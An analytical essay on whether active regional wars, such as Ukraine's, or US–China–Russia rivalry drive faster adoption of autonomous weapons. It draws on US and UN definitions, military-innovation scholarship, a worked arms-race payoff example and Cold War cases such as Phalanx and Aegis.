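# Do active regional conflicts or great-power rivalry drive the adoption of autonomous weapons faster?

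## What counts as an autonomous weapon and as faster adoption

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies have had simple ones since about 1980, mainly guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship. Cheap drones and image-recognition software have since let engineers build more kinds, which armed forces are adopting both in active wars and through great-power rivalry. In the war that followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, jamming cuts the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is useful. The great powers, chiefly the United States, China and Russia, also develop such weapons in peacetime for a war they may one day fight with each other.

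Analysts disagree about whether regional conflicts or great-power rivalry drives adoption faster, and some think the supply of technology and the ability of armed forces to absorb it matter more than either. They disagree partly because they define the terms differently. Someone who counts every drone with tracking software as autonomous will date the change years earlier than someone who counts only drones that select their own targets. "Faster" is also unclear, because a military can invent a weapon before others do but start using it after them.

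### The American definition

Most discussions start from Directive 3000.09, the US military's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". This includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which an operator can override but which need no further input to attack. The 2012 version used the phrase "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted the removal of "human", but this changes little because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

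A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank them, time the shot and steer the last stretch of the flight, as long as the operator chooses the target. A "specific target group" means a particular formation of tanks or flight of aircraft, and the glossary expressly excludes a general class of targets or a model of tank. A drone sent to attack a particular column of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same drone would be autonomous if it were sent to destroy any tank it found in a valley.

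The line is less firm in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive leaves open whether the swarm may attack them one by one and still count as attacking a group that a human chose.

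The definition of an autonomous weapon also depends on what the weapon can do, while the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what its users intend it to do. Just Security reports that the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can recognise and track targets and coordinate attacks, and that Anduril has marketed them as having an operator who only supervises. Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack. A change of orders or settings would move the same drone from one category to the other.

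### The wording in Geneva

The main international forum on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 parties meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) works on "lethal autonomous weapon systems", or LAWS. The GGE's *Rolling text*, a draft from December 2025, defines such a system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening.

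The draft definition includes "identify" as well as "select and engage", the two verbs the Pentagon uses. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, recorded that the chair had put "identify" back into the draft. Read strictly, the extra verb narrows the definition to exclude a weapon that attacks alone after a human has identified the target. But the Pentagon defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, so on this point the two definitions probably cover much the same weapons.

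They differ more in scope. The Geneva wording concerns lethal systems covered by the CCW. The Department of Defense directive also covers non-lethal force but excludes cyber capabilities, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and mines. Excluding mines is more a policy choice than a logical one. Kallenborn, in *Swords and Shields*, calls mines "extremely simple autonomous weapons" because a mechanical trigger selects the target.

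The two agree on classes of targets. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' session, the chair explained that a system still counts as autonomous when humans give it a category of targets and it determines which objects within that category to attack. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) called this characterisation "workable and principled" and urged governments not to weaken or narrow it. The chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* had earlier found no agreed definition in use in international forums.

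### How much human control

Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who approves each attack. Many people, including some senior American officers, believe it does. (A human "on the loop" can stop an attack, and a human "out of the loop" has no part once the weapon is active.) Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, reports that its drafters deliberately left the phrase out and instead required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". On this reading, a commander who authorises a mission and an operator who launches a missile have both exercised judgment, even if nobody can recall the missile and its own seeker finds the target.

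Nobody has specified how much judgment is "appropriate." American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level varies with the weapon and its surroundings. The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the standard more specific in a June 2026 draft law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to give operators a way to supervise a system and stop its attack, and to record how the system selected its targets.

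The directive's main practical effect is to require that three senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and that three approve them again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are operator-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles and other objects. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need," which gives the Pentagon a shortcut in wartime. These rules come from the 2023 text, which President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update by early September 2026, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

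### Five systems on one scale

The table is ordered from remote control to full autonomy, and its last entry is a system that fires nothing. An FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap drone that a pilot flies by watching its camera feed. A loitering munition is an expendable armed drone that circles over an area until it or its operator finds a target, then dives at it.

| System | Who chooses the target | What the human does after launch or activation | Place under Directive 3000.09 |
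|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted FPV drone | The pilot | Steers it to impact | Outside, as a manually guided munition |
| Drone with terminal guidance | The pilot | Hands over to software for the last stretch | Semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun in automatic mode | Software | Watches, and can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
| Radar-hunting loitering munition | Software | Nothing | Autonomous |
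| Target-recommending system | A human, from the software's proposals | Orders each attack | Outside, as not a weapon |

Terminal guidance is the hardest of these to classify because a bystander couldn't tell whether the pilot or the software chose the target. In the simplest case, a pilot locks on to a vehicle, jamming breaks the link, and software holds the drone on course for the last few hundred metres. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an interview with Schneider, Horowitz says some Ukrainian drones may also carry a library of permitted targets that their software can use after the link fails. Such a drone is autonomous if the software chooses the target, but not if the library only helps it track a tank the pilot had already picked.

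Two radar-homing weapons whose sensors do similar work can be classed differently depending on whether a human had a particular radar in mind. A pilot who believes that an enemy radar is at a certain place can fire a missile that switches on its seeker late in flight and homes in on the signal. Horowitz classes that missile as semi-autonomous. Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition of the early 1990s, also homes in on radar signals, but it searches for them, and nobody needs to know beforehand which radar it will hit. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

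A ship's gun such as the American Phalanx is fully automatic only when its operator switches it to that mode, typically because more missiles are coming in than a person could track. It ranks below the Harpy on the scale because someone still monitors it.

Software that recommends targets, which militaries call a decision-support system, does not count here as an autonomous weapon, but it is hard to place on the scale. Although a person still orders the attack, as with a piloted drone, the software finds and sorts possible targets. That may put it closer to the Harpy, particularly if officers approve its proposals without much thought. Horowitz worries more about commanders trusting such tools too much than about drone swarms.

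### Four meanings of "faster"

Adoption begins when a prototype leaves the workshop. First fielding follows, then routine use at scale, and finally doctrine and organisation, when a military writes the weapon into its manuals and builds units around it. The Pentagon counts a weapon, even a prototype, as fielded once it is made available for operational use rather than for tests or exercises. By that standard, a workshop that hands twenty experimental drones to a front-line brigade has fielded a weapon that day. Changes to doctrine and organisation take longer. The Pentagon began to set deadlines for an Autonomous Warfare Command only in late 2026, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

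A claim that one driver is faster may therefore mean that it leads to earlier invention, earlier fielding, greater numbers or less human control, and the same driver may not lead to all four. A rich state at peace could build the first working prototype and keep it on a test range for ten years. A country under invasion might field a cruder version within months because it will accept failures that a peacetime review would not. The rich state could then place the largest order. Two historians could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether rivalry or war was faster.

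Drone counts are the measure most likely to mislead. An army may fly a million drones with a human pilot controlling each one, in which case the war has increased the number of drones but not their autonomy. The degree of human control is a more relevant measure, but it is very hard to observe. As the Altius case suggests, an outsider can count airframes but cannot see the settings or the orders.

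Horowitz told Schneider that some 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, so a comparison based only on first fielding would have been settled long ago. Nearly all the present argument concerns newer weapons that use trained image recognition, attack as well as defend, and may be cheap enough to lose. These will spread at different speeds. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, separates home-made systems, which almost anyone can assemble, from military products on open sale and from "boutique" systems that only the wealthiest states can afford. Wars may well speed the adoption of home-made systems, and great-power budgets the adoption of boutique ones. The paper adds that a weapon needs an "adoption advantage" over conventional alternatives before anyone will adopt it, and that conventional weapons still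 had the edge in many areas at the time of writing.

### Why the two drivers overlap

An active regional conflict is a war in one region in which great powers are not fighting each other directly. Great-power rivalry is military competition among the strongest states, short of war between them. The most important cases meet both definitions. Russia is a great power and has been at war in Ukraine since 2022. The United States arms itself with China in mind and fought Iran in 2026; NOTUS reports that the Pentagon used AI-powered systems in large operations in both Iran and Venezuela. A weapon that the United States bought for the Pacific but first fired in the Gulf would fall under both definitions. An armed standoff such as Korea's, with forces in place and little fighting, does not clearly meet either one.

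Regional conflict and great-power rivalry can both contribute to a single decision. Horowitz gives three reasons why the Pentagon rewrote its directive in 2023: the war in Ukraine had shown that electronic warfare can disable remotely piloted drones, AI had advanced, and Pentagon rules required a review after ten years. In the same article, he argues that the United States needs autonomous weapons because it may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, so the prospect of a larger war was also much of the motive.

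To say that a war or a rivalry drives adoption is to say that adoption would have come later without it. The length of the delay matters too, since a war that brings a weapon forward by six months has driven its adoption only weakly. Each cause may also hide the other's effect. If the rivalry would have produced the same drone in the same year, taking away the war changes nothing, even if the war visibly contributed. Sorting weapons into those driven by war and those driven by rivalry therefore can't settle the question.

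Economic history is of limited help in comparing the two drivers. In *Comment on Scharre*, Gross cites the economist Vernon Ruttan's view that it takes "a major war, or the threat of major war" to mobilise the resources for large technical advances. Gross's own research on the Second World War supports this, but Ruttan's phrase covers both drivers. Gross also points out that the wartime advances drew on existing science, talent and factories, which lends some support to the view that supply determines the pace of adoption.

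### Two comparisons

One way to test such a claim is to compare militaries at war with similar ones at peace, or militaries deep in the rivalry with equally rich ones outside it. Similar militaries are hard to find, though. Besides being at war, Ukraine differs from its peaceful neighbours in the foreign aid it receives and in how much risk its commanders will accept.

The alternative is to compare one military before and after a war begins. This holds the country constant, but not the available technology. Image recognition would have improved between 2021 and 2025 even without an invasion, so the fighting did not cause all of the rise in autonomy over those years.

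Each comparison can partly correct the other's errors. In an invented example, a military at war goes from no drones with terminal guidance to 10,000 in four years, while a similar one at peace goes from none to 1,000. Better technology would then have brought the first military roughly 1,000 without the war, and the war accounts for the other 9,000. This estimate holds only if the military at peace learned nothing from the war. The Pentagon plainly did learn from Ukraine, so it is a poor control, and using it as one understates the war's effect.

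The effect of rivalry is harder to test than that of war because rivalry has no clear start date. Competition between Washington and Beijing grew over many years, so the evidence has to come mostly from comparing countries rather than from comparing adoption before and after. Secrecy biases those comparisons. Gross notes that governments often classify their most advanced military technology, whereas anyone can photograph the wreckage of a drone that crashes in a Ukrainian field.

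## The case that war sets the pace

People who think war drives adoption faster than rivalry point to the pressures of fighting. Jamming cuts the link between a drone and its pilot, which makes drones that can finish an attack alone more valuable. Losses leave units short of people, so commanders look for machines that need fewer operators. Combat shows within days whether a new weapon works. And a government that may lose a war will accept failures and shortcuts it would refuse in peacetime.

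McAuliffe (2026) applies this reasoning to Russia and Ukraine in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*. Both countries have fielded drones that use AI to navigate, recognise targets and steer themselves into them. Fully autonomous drones do not yet dominate the battlefield, but McAuliffe thinks hundreds or thousands could plausibly be operating there within a few years. The pressures behind this trend require different amounts of autonomy, and some require none.

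### Jamming and the lost link

The pilot of an FPV drone depends on two radio signals, one carrying commands to the drone and the other video back. Defenders place jammers near the things they want to protect, so the signals often fail on the final approach, when the pilot most needs them. Terminal-guidance software lets some of these drones hit their targets anyway. In an exercise without jamming, the same software would add little to what a good pilot can do.

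Wars without jamming create much less of this demand. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, observes that the insurgents whom American forces fought after 2001 could not fake electronic signals or keep aircraft out of an area, so remotely piloted drones did well against them. Years before the full invasion of 2022, by contrast, Russian forces in eastern Ukraine were interfering with American drones that were helping the Ukrainian government. Autonomy is therefore valuable when the enemy is good at electronic warfare, which is not the case in many wars.

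Even against an enemy that jams radio links, a simpler fix than autonomy may work. A fibre-optic drone unspools a thin glass cable as it flies, and the cable carries video and commands that radio jammers can't affect. The pilot keeps control until impact, so the drone needs no autonomy. Russian and Ukrainian units both fly these drones, which are as much a product of wartime urgency as terminal guidance is. An army under fire wants to hit its target and has no particular reason to prefer an autonomous weapon for doing so.

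The cable adds weight, limits range, can snag or break, and still requires one pilot for each drone. Autonomy is therefore still useful, mainly at longer distances or where pilots are scarce. But jamming on the final approach creates a need only for terminal guidance, which the Pentagon counts as semi-autonomous. Software has to choose the target only when the link fails before the pilot has found one. Even then, a missile with stored coordinates can hit a building without a link, so software is needed to choose mainly when targets move.

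According to The Signal (2025), Matthew Tattar of the US Naval War College argues in the book *Innovation and Adaptation in War* that militaries copy and counter new technology so quickly that the advantage of having it first soon disappears. This counts against the military value of early adoption more than against the claim that war speeds adoption, because fast copying spreads a weapon to both armies. Fast countering is a bigger problem for that claim, because a commander may never order a weapon in large numbers if the enemy learns, for instance, to fool its software with decoys.

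### Too few soldiers

Ukraine is short of infantry. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reported that its front-line units often had 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength, and that the army was replacing soldiers with drones, ground robots, sensor networks, minefields and artillery directed by unmanned systems. Unlike a peacetime army with full ranks, an army this short of soldiers has a strong reason to adopt machines.

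But most of these substitutes do not choose their own targets. A soldier who leaves a trench to fly drones from a cellar is safer, but the army still needs a pilot for every drone in the air and people to arm and repair the drones. A shortage of infantry therefore explains why an army would want unmanned weapons, but not yet why it would want them to be autonomous.

Remote control moves the shortage of people from infantry to pilots. A brigade that has run out of trained pilots can fly more drones only if software takes over part of the work. Terminal guidance saves little labour, since a person still flies almost the whole mission. Letting one operator launch several drones and leave them to search for targets saves much more, and it makes the drones autonomous weapons. So the shortage of people is a better argument for full autonomy than jamming is. But the shortage takes longer to have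 an effect, because casualties build up over years, and a short war would create little of this pressure.

### Combat as a test

Engineers train image-recognition software on examples, and a front line produces a lot of footage of real vehicles under nets, in mud and in smoke, often from the same cheap cameras that the software will later rely on. Combat also tests the software, because a workshop can change it, send out a drone and learn within days whether the drone hit its target. In Small Wars Journal's *Shaping the Modern Adaptation and Innovation Model* (2026), the Ukrainian colonel Mykyta Zhuiko credits this fast feedback, together with commercial parts and rapid prototyping, for how quickly Ukraine built up its drone forces.

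Much of that change began with small units and volunteer networks that experimented with drone tactics. Combat showed which tactics worked, and the state then paid for them and made them standard. Zhuiko gives the example of Robert Brovdi, whose unit became the template for Ukraine's drone forces. Scholars of military innovation long knew more about change started by generals and ministers than about change started by fighting units. An earlier example of the second kind comes from the Spanish Civil War, when German crews turned an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun on tanks. The crews knew what it could do as soon as they fired it, but the army at home took longer to accept the result and dismissed the idea in a 1937 review of anti-tank weapons. The gun later became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the Second World War.

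The standard argument against relying on war for innovation comes from the political scientist Stephen Peter Rosen, in *Winning the Next War* (1991). Armies in combat get plenty of feedback, but Rosen holds that they often do not know what to measure. In the First World War, the British army judged success by how far the front line moved, and the tank's value became clear only when planners began to count how many men an attack used up. In the Second World War, American submarine crews learned to sink merchant ships well before their navy understood how the sinkings affected Japan's economy. Analysts who chose bombing targets in Germany had poor data, overrated the attacks on ball-bearing factories and were late to recognise the importance of oil.

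Drone warfare is open to the same mistake. A unit that counts hits will favour whatever raises the count, whether or not it helps to win. Ukraine's defence minister has set a benchmark of more than 200 Russian casualties per square kilometre. Livingstone reports that the minister believes further advance becomes impossible at that level. If the benchmark proves a poor guide to victory, Ukraine will have quickly bought the wrong drones. A misleading measure can delay adoption, as it did with the tank, or speed up the adoption of weapons that do not deserve it. Rosen's objection therefore weakens the claim that war leads to good choices more than the claim that it leads to fast ones.

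A fix that works on one front may also fail on another. Haelig argues that success against insurgents gave American planners no reliable evidence about a war with a major power, because the insurgents couldn't interfere with the systems being tested. Haelig compares this to the British tank attack at Cambrai in 1917, from which Allied planners drew general lessons about combined-arms warfare that served them badly in 1940. Autonomous weapons may be especially prone to this problem. Training software to find armoured vehicles in Ukrainian fields does little to help it find ships in the Taiwan Strait. But engineers can retrain software faster than they can redesign a tank, and what they have learned about building cheap guidance systems would probably still apply.

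Peacetime tests also mislead. Kuo (2021) criticizes analysts for concentrating on beneficial innovations and overlooking those that leave a force weaker in war. One example is an almost all-tank force that its army expected to fight with virtually no help from infantry or artillery. Combat evidence is partial and sometimes misleading, but a military that has not fought for decades may have none.

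### The prospect of defeat

Theo Farrell of King's College London opens *Improving in War* (2010) by arguing that war forces militaries to refine their tactics and technologies or risk defeat. Zhuiko applies this argument to Ukraine, where the threat to the country's survival reduced bureaucratic obstacles and made people less tolerant of delay. The Pentagon can also waive rules when there is an urgent military need.

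Professional habits are harder to change. Rosen argues that militaries adopt a new way of fighting in peacetime only when respected senior officers support it and create a path to promotion for those who practise it. This can take a generation, as junior officers rise to command. War speeds up the process because officers who are killed or who fail are replaced. The US Navy replaced many of its submarine commanders during the Second World War, and the younger officers who took over were disproportionately effective.

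Murray (2009), in *Military Adaptation in War*, agrees that war speeds up technical change because both sides race to bring better weapons to the front. But Murray finds that most militaries first try to impose their pre-war ideas on the war they are fighting, and adapt only after heavy losses. Part of the reason is that armies train soldiers to obey, while adaptation requires juniors to question their superiors' beliefs. The forces that adapt fastest tend to be those that judged their peacetime exercises honestly, so some of the speed seen in wartime comes from work done before the war.

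Rosen also argues that a war may be decided before a force can define the problem, gather information, build equipment and retrain its people. One of the book's examples is the external fuel tank that let American fighters escort bombers deep into Germany. Rosen attributes its success less to learning than to desperation and a helpful German reaction, and concludes that the American air commander, Henry Arnold, "got lucky".

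Zhuiko replies that Rosen correctly described industrial-age militaries but that those limits no longer apply. Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch in February 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion. Rosen counts the creation of a new combat arm as a major innovation, so the new branch appears to qualify. It is good evidence that a war can quickly move a weapon from improvised use into military organisation, but weaker evidence about autonomy, since a drone branch could consist entirely of pilots with radio controllers. Ukraine also had more than two years to learn, because it had been fighting in the east since 2014. Rosen's point about time depends on how long a war lasts. A two-year reorganisation comes too late in an eighteen-month war, but the full-scale war in Ukraine has lasted more than four years.

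Not every war creates this kind of urgency. According to Haelig, almost two decades of counterinsurgency had little visible effect on the pace or direction of American military innovation, although they may have produced the first generation of military drones. Most large programmes were still meant for a war with a major power. British brigades in Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, did adapt after 2007, but Farrell describes a shift away from combat power and towards influencing the population. The Cove, an Australian Army website, summarises Farrell's theory as allowing that a force may improve simply by carrying out its existing routines better. Neither the United States nor Britain was fighting for its survival, so the argument from urgency applies much more to countries in Ukraine's position than to countries at war in general.

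If danger matters more than combat, a state under enough threat might adopt autonomous weapons quickly without fighting. Clark, Patt and Crone, writing for the Hudson Institute, argue that the arrangements that speed up learning in war can also support competition short of war. A military could, for example, make a move, watch how its rival responds and adjust. That would narrow war's advantage in learning without removing it, because a rival in peacetime can hide the best countermeasures it would have to use in combat.

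### A near-certain effect of unknown size

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) sets out the whole causal chain from smaller wars to catastrophic risk. Its category of non-great-power conflict includes wars between a great power and a smaller state, such as the war in Ukraine. The paper asks whether these conflicts are a much smaller source of catastrophic risk than great-power war, and looks at three dangers: war between great powers, catastrophic terrorism and loss of control over advanced AI. It discusses the faster spread of military AI mainly under the first, as one way a smaller war could make a great-power war more likely.

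Forces at war develop AI-enabled weapons under pressure to adapt. They prove the weapons in combat rather than on a test range, so little time passes between building a prototype and showing that it works. Partners then pass on the weapons and the lessons. Russia has used Iranian drone designs in Ukraine, for example, and the lessons have fed into systems that later reached the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon. Other militaries see what worked and spend more on autonomous systems and on defences against them, which puts pressure on their rivals to do the same.

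Kempkey and colleagues judge it "close to certain" that these wars speed the development and diffusion of AI-enabled capability. They point to the exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, to the spread of battle-tested systems and to rising defence spending on autonomy in several states. They are much less sure whether this acceleration makes great-power war more likely. In their view, that depends on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, whether states are racing or merely modernising, and whether a race would end in war or in stable deterrence.

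The near-certainty applies only to the direction of the effect. According to the paper, its probability ratings express confidence that something will rise or fall, not by how much, so rivalry could still speed adoption more than war does. "AI-enabled capability" is also a wider category than autonomous weapons. One of the paper's Ukrainian examples, Avengers, is a decision-support system that scans drone footage and flags possible targets. The paper adds that nobody has yet fielded fully autonomous swarms.

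Kempkey and colleagues are also less certain that war overrides caution. They consider it plausible that time pressure and scarcity would lead forces to deploy AI systems they cannot adequately control, but only if safety measures greatly reduce speed or capability and commanders value those more than reliability. Commanders have good reason to value reliability, because a drone that mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one endangers the unit that launched it, and that unit may refuse to use it again.

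The paper concedes that much of today's investment in autonomous systems may have little to do with any particular war. A defence ministry that already planned to buy drones can cite Ukraine when it asks for the money, and its budget will rise after 2022 whether or not the war changed its plans.

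## The case that great-power rivalry sets the pace

Many of the weapons plans that gained funding after the invasion of Ukraine predated it, and the largest were plans for a war between great powers. NDU Press (2023), the publisher of the Pentagon's National Defense University, described the United States and China as racing to build AI into weapons that select and attack targets on their own. On this view, rivalry determines which weapons exist, and a regional war only brings some purchases forward.

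On this view, rivalry sets the pace partly because few states other than great powers have paid for research that may take ten or twenty years to produce a weapon. These powers also expect a war that would need more autonomy than trench fighting does, and each side fears that the other will automate first.

### Research with a distant payoff

An army under attack spends its money on what will work next month, so slow research needs a sponsor that expects to face a rival for decades. The United States set up the military research agency now called DARPA within months of the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. Gross notes that the Pentagon was the leading funder of AI research for most of the field's more than 60 years. The software in a Ukrainian drone builds partly on research that no front-line workshop could have paid for.

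Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, trace how the United States has managed the private companies that develop autonomous weapons. They expect strong geopolitical competition to make governments ready to invest heavily in military innovation, but also less willing to let private experts work independently. Tight state control reduces what those experts can achieve, so rivalry may increase funding while slowing their work.

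The Pentagon also matters less to AI research than it once did. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, observes that companies and universities now lead much of this research. If military software closely resembles commercial software, it will spread quickly and no state will keep a lead for long. Research done only for the military is harder to copy, so it rewards early adopters more. Great-power funding should therefore matter most for products with no civilian market, such as a missile seeker that can distinguish a warship from a decoy.

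Wealth alone does not seem to be enough to drive adoption. Gross argues that the United States had less incentive to upend its own military during its three or four decades as the dominant power, and that competition from China is now changing this. If so, the lack of a serious rival had held adoption back, as the rivalry argument would predict.

### What a war over Taiwan would require

A drone pilot in eastern Ukraine often sits within twenty kilometres of the target. Guam, the site of the nearest large bases on American soil, is about 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. The distance matters because a ship can move while a missile is in flight. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes an hour to cover 900 kilometres, and a ship at 20 knots can travel 37 kilometres in that time. To hit the ship, the missile must either receive new directions on the way or search for the ship itself.

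Both sides would try to cut the links that carry such directions. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* adds that a link can reveal a weapon's position, and that there is always some delay between an order and its execution. A fibre-optic drone could not trail its cable across an ocean. An invasion would also put more ships to sea within hours than pilots could attack one at a time.

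In these conditions, terminal guidance would not be enough, because a weapon would need to search a wide area and select its own target. The Arms Control Association found autonomy advancing fastest in the air and under water, where there is less clutter to confuse the software. Autonomy is harder on the surface of the Taiwan Strait, because it is full of merchant ships and Chinese forces have practised moving troops on civilian ferries.

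All this is a forecast about a war that may never happen. Expecting a war gives a military a reason to want autonomy but no deadline for adopting it, and such forecasts have often led to prototypes that went no further. The same article lists three experimental aircraft built to test autonomy: the American X-47B, the British Taranis and the French-led nEUROn. None of them entered service as a weapon.

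### The fear of holding back alone

Fear of a rival could determine when a state adopts autonomous weapons. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) quotes a 2016 speech by Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defense. Work imagined competitors who "go to Terminators" while American machines still only help humans, and asked how the United States would respond if the Terminators made decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

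This example uses invented numbers to show how this fear could lead two governments to automate when neither wants to. Powers A and B each decide whether to keep humans choosing targets (restrain) or let weapons choose them (automate). Neither can see the other's decision, because it is contained in software and orders. Higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first.

| | B restrains | B automates |
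|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A automates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A and B both do best when both restrain. If A were certain that B would restrain, A would restrain too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3, because automating alone would bring a military advantage but also weapons that A could not fully control. If A were certain that B would automate, A would automate too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0.

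A doesn't know whether B will show restraint, so its choice depends on the probability, *p*, that it gives to B doing so. On average, restraint is worth 4*p* to A, and automation is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above two-thirds. If A sees a 60 per cent chance that B will show restraint, it expects 2.4 from restraint and 2.6 from automation, so it automates. If B makes the same estimate, both automate and end up with 2, although both would have preferred the 4 from mutual restraint.

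Restraint can become the better choice if restraining alone is less disastrous. If that outcome is worth 1 instead of 0, restraint is worth 1 + 3*p* and is better than automation once *p* passes one-half. At 60 per cent, A now expects 2.8 from restraint and 2.6 from automation. Both powers restrain, although neither trusts the other any more than before. A government might make restraining alone less disastrous by having forces that could survive an opening attack and fight on under human control. It might also keep a tested autonomous mode switched off until needed, but a rival that learned of this mode would have reason to lower its own estimate of *p*.

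This remedy fails if automating alone is attractive enough, say worth 5. Each power then does better by automating, whatever the other does, even if the value of lone restraint rises from 0 to 1. Restraint becomes possible again only if something lowers the value of automating alone below 4, such as a cheap countermeasure or evidence that the weapons often hit the wrong targets. Game theorists call the situation a stag hunt when automating alone is worth 3 and a prisoner's dilemma when it is worth 5. Much of the disagreement about whether rivals can avoid automating is about which of the two they are in.

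An agreement could also help by raising *p*, provided each side could check that the other was complying. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) reports that the great powers' attempts around 1900 to limit submarines, poison gas and other new weapons had mixed results. Autonomy is harder to inspect than a submarine because it can depend on a drone's settings.

Ukraine and Russia face similar choices, so the example does not apply only to great powers. But rivals at peace can't examine each other's wreckage as armies at war can, so they have to guess what the other side has, and a mistaken guess can start a large programme. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) recalls that American physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The United States still tested the bomb in 1945, having built it partly because it feared Germany would build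 one. Germany never came close to a bomb and had surrendered two months before the test.

### "When Speed Kills"

Michael Horowitz examined these pressures in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*. His talk of the same name, summarised in GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, focused on how autonomous weapons may act faster than weapons under human control and may leave people with less control over what happens in battle.

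Speed makes it dangerous to be the slower side, so that side scores 0 in the table. The risk of losing control makes automation unattractive even for a side that automates alone, so that side scores 3 rather than 5. Grauer (2020), in *Article Review 137*, reports Horowitz's view that arms races could follow if fear of what others are doing outweighs officers' unease about systems they do not fully trust. Civilian and military AI research overlap, so a government can't easily tell how far its rival has got. This uncertainty feeds the fear and makes agreements harder to write.

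Horowitz did not conclude that a race was under way. According to Grauer, he thought progress towards autonomous weapons was unlikely to upset peacetime stability in the short term and was less sure about the longer term. He was also cautious about crises. Fast weapons might give an advantage to whoever strikes first, but a commander unsure how either side's weapons will behave may prefer to wait. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's warning that a country fighting at machine speed can also lose faster.

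Militaries have their own reasons for caution, as Horowitz (2026) explains in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Armed forces want their systems to work, and American officials have found AI hard to adopt partly because they can't fully test it. That suggests a stag hunt more than a prisoner's dilemma, at least for nuclear forces, the article's main subject. A commander may accept more risk with a cheap drone than with a nuclear warning system.

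Rivalry also affects the two sides unequally. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue that a state is more likely to accept risky autonomy when it fears losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Their main example is Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed Russian torpedo with intercontinental range, which President Putin presented in 2018 as a response to American missile defences. They found no evidence that it could choose its target, so it may not meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. The United States, which has more confidence in its deterrent, decided against flying its new B-21 bomber without a crew on nuclear missions.

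### Three weapons from the Cold War

Older autonomous weapons offer a better test than forecasts because their history is complete. The Phalanx, a ship's gun, looks at first like the product of a regional war. On 21 October 1967, Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer *Eilat* with Soviet-made missiles. It was the first warship sunk by missiles fired from another vessel, and navies everywhere took notice. American engineers developed the Phalanx in the years that followed.

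But the US Navy had a reason to want such a gun before the *Eilat* sank. The Soviet fleet, which the Americans expected to fight, already carried anti-ship missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) cites the Phalanx in discussing how reaction times can become too short for people to manage. Soviet missiles would have created that problem even if the *Eilat* had not been sunk. The sinking probably brought the gun forward by some years, though nobody can say how many, but the first operational Phalanx did not go to sea until 1980, thirteen years after the sinking.

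Aegis, the American system that links a ship's radar to its air-defence missiles, has a clearer origin in the Cold War. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) lists it among existing systems that can run in "auto-fire" mode. The US Navy began studies for it in the mid-1960s, before the attack on the *Eilat*, because it feared that Soviet aircraft, ships and submarines would fire more missiles at once than a crew could handle. The first Aegis cruiser entered service in 1983. Few countries would have paid for nearly twenty years of development without a lasting rival.

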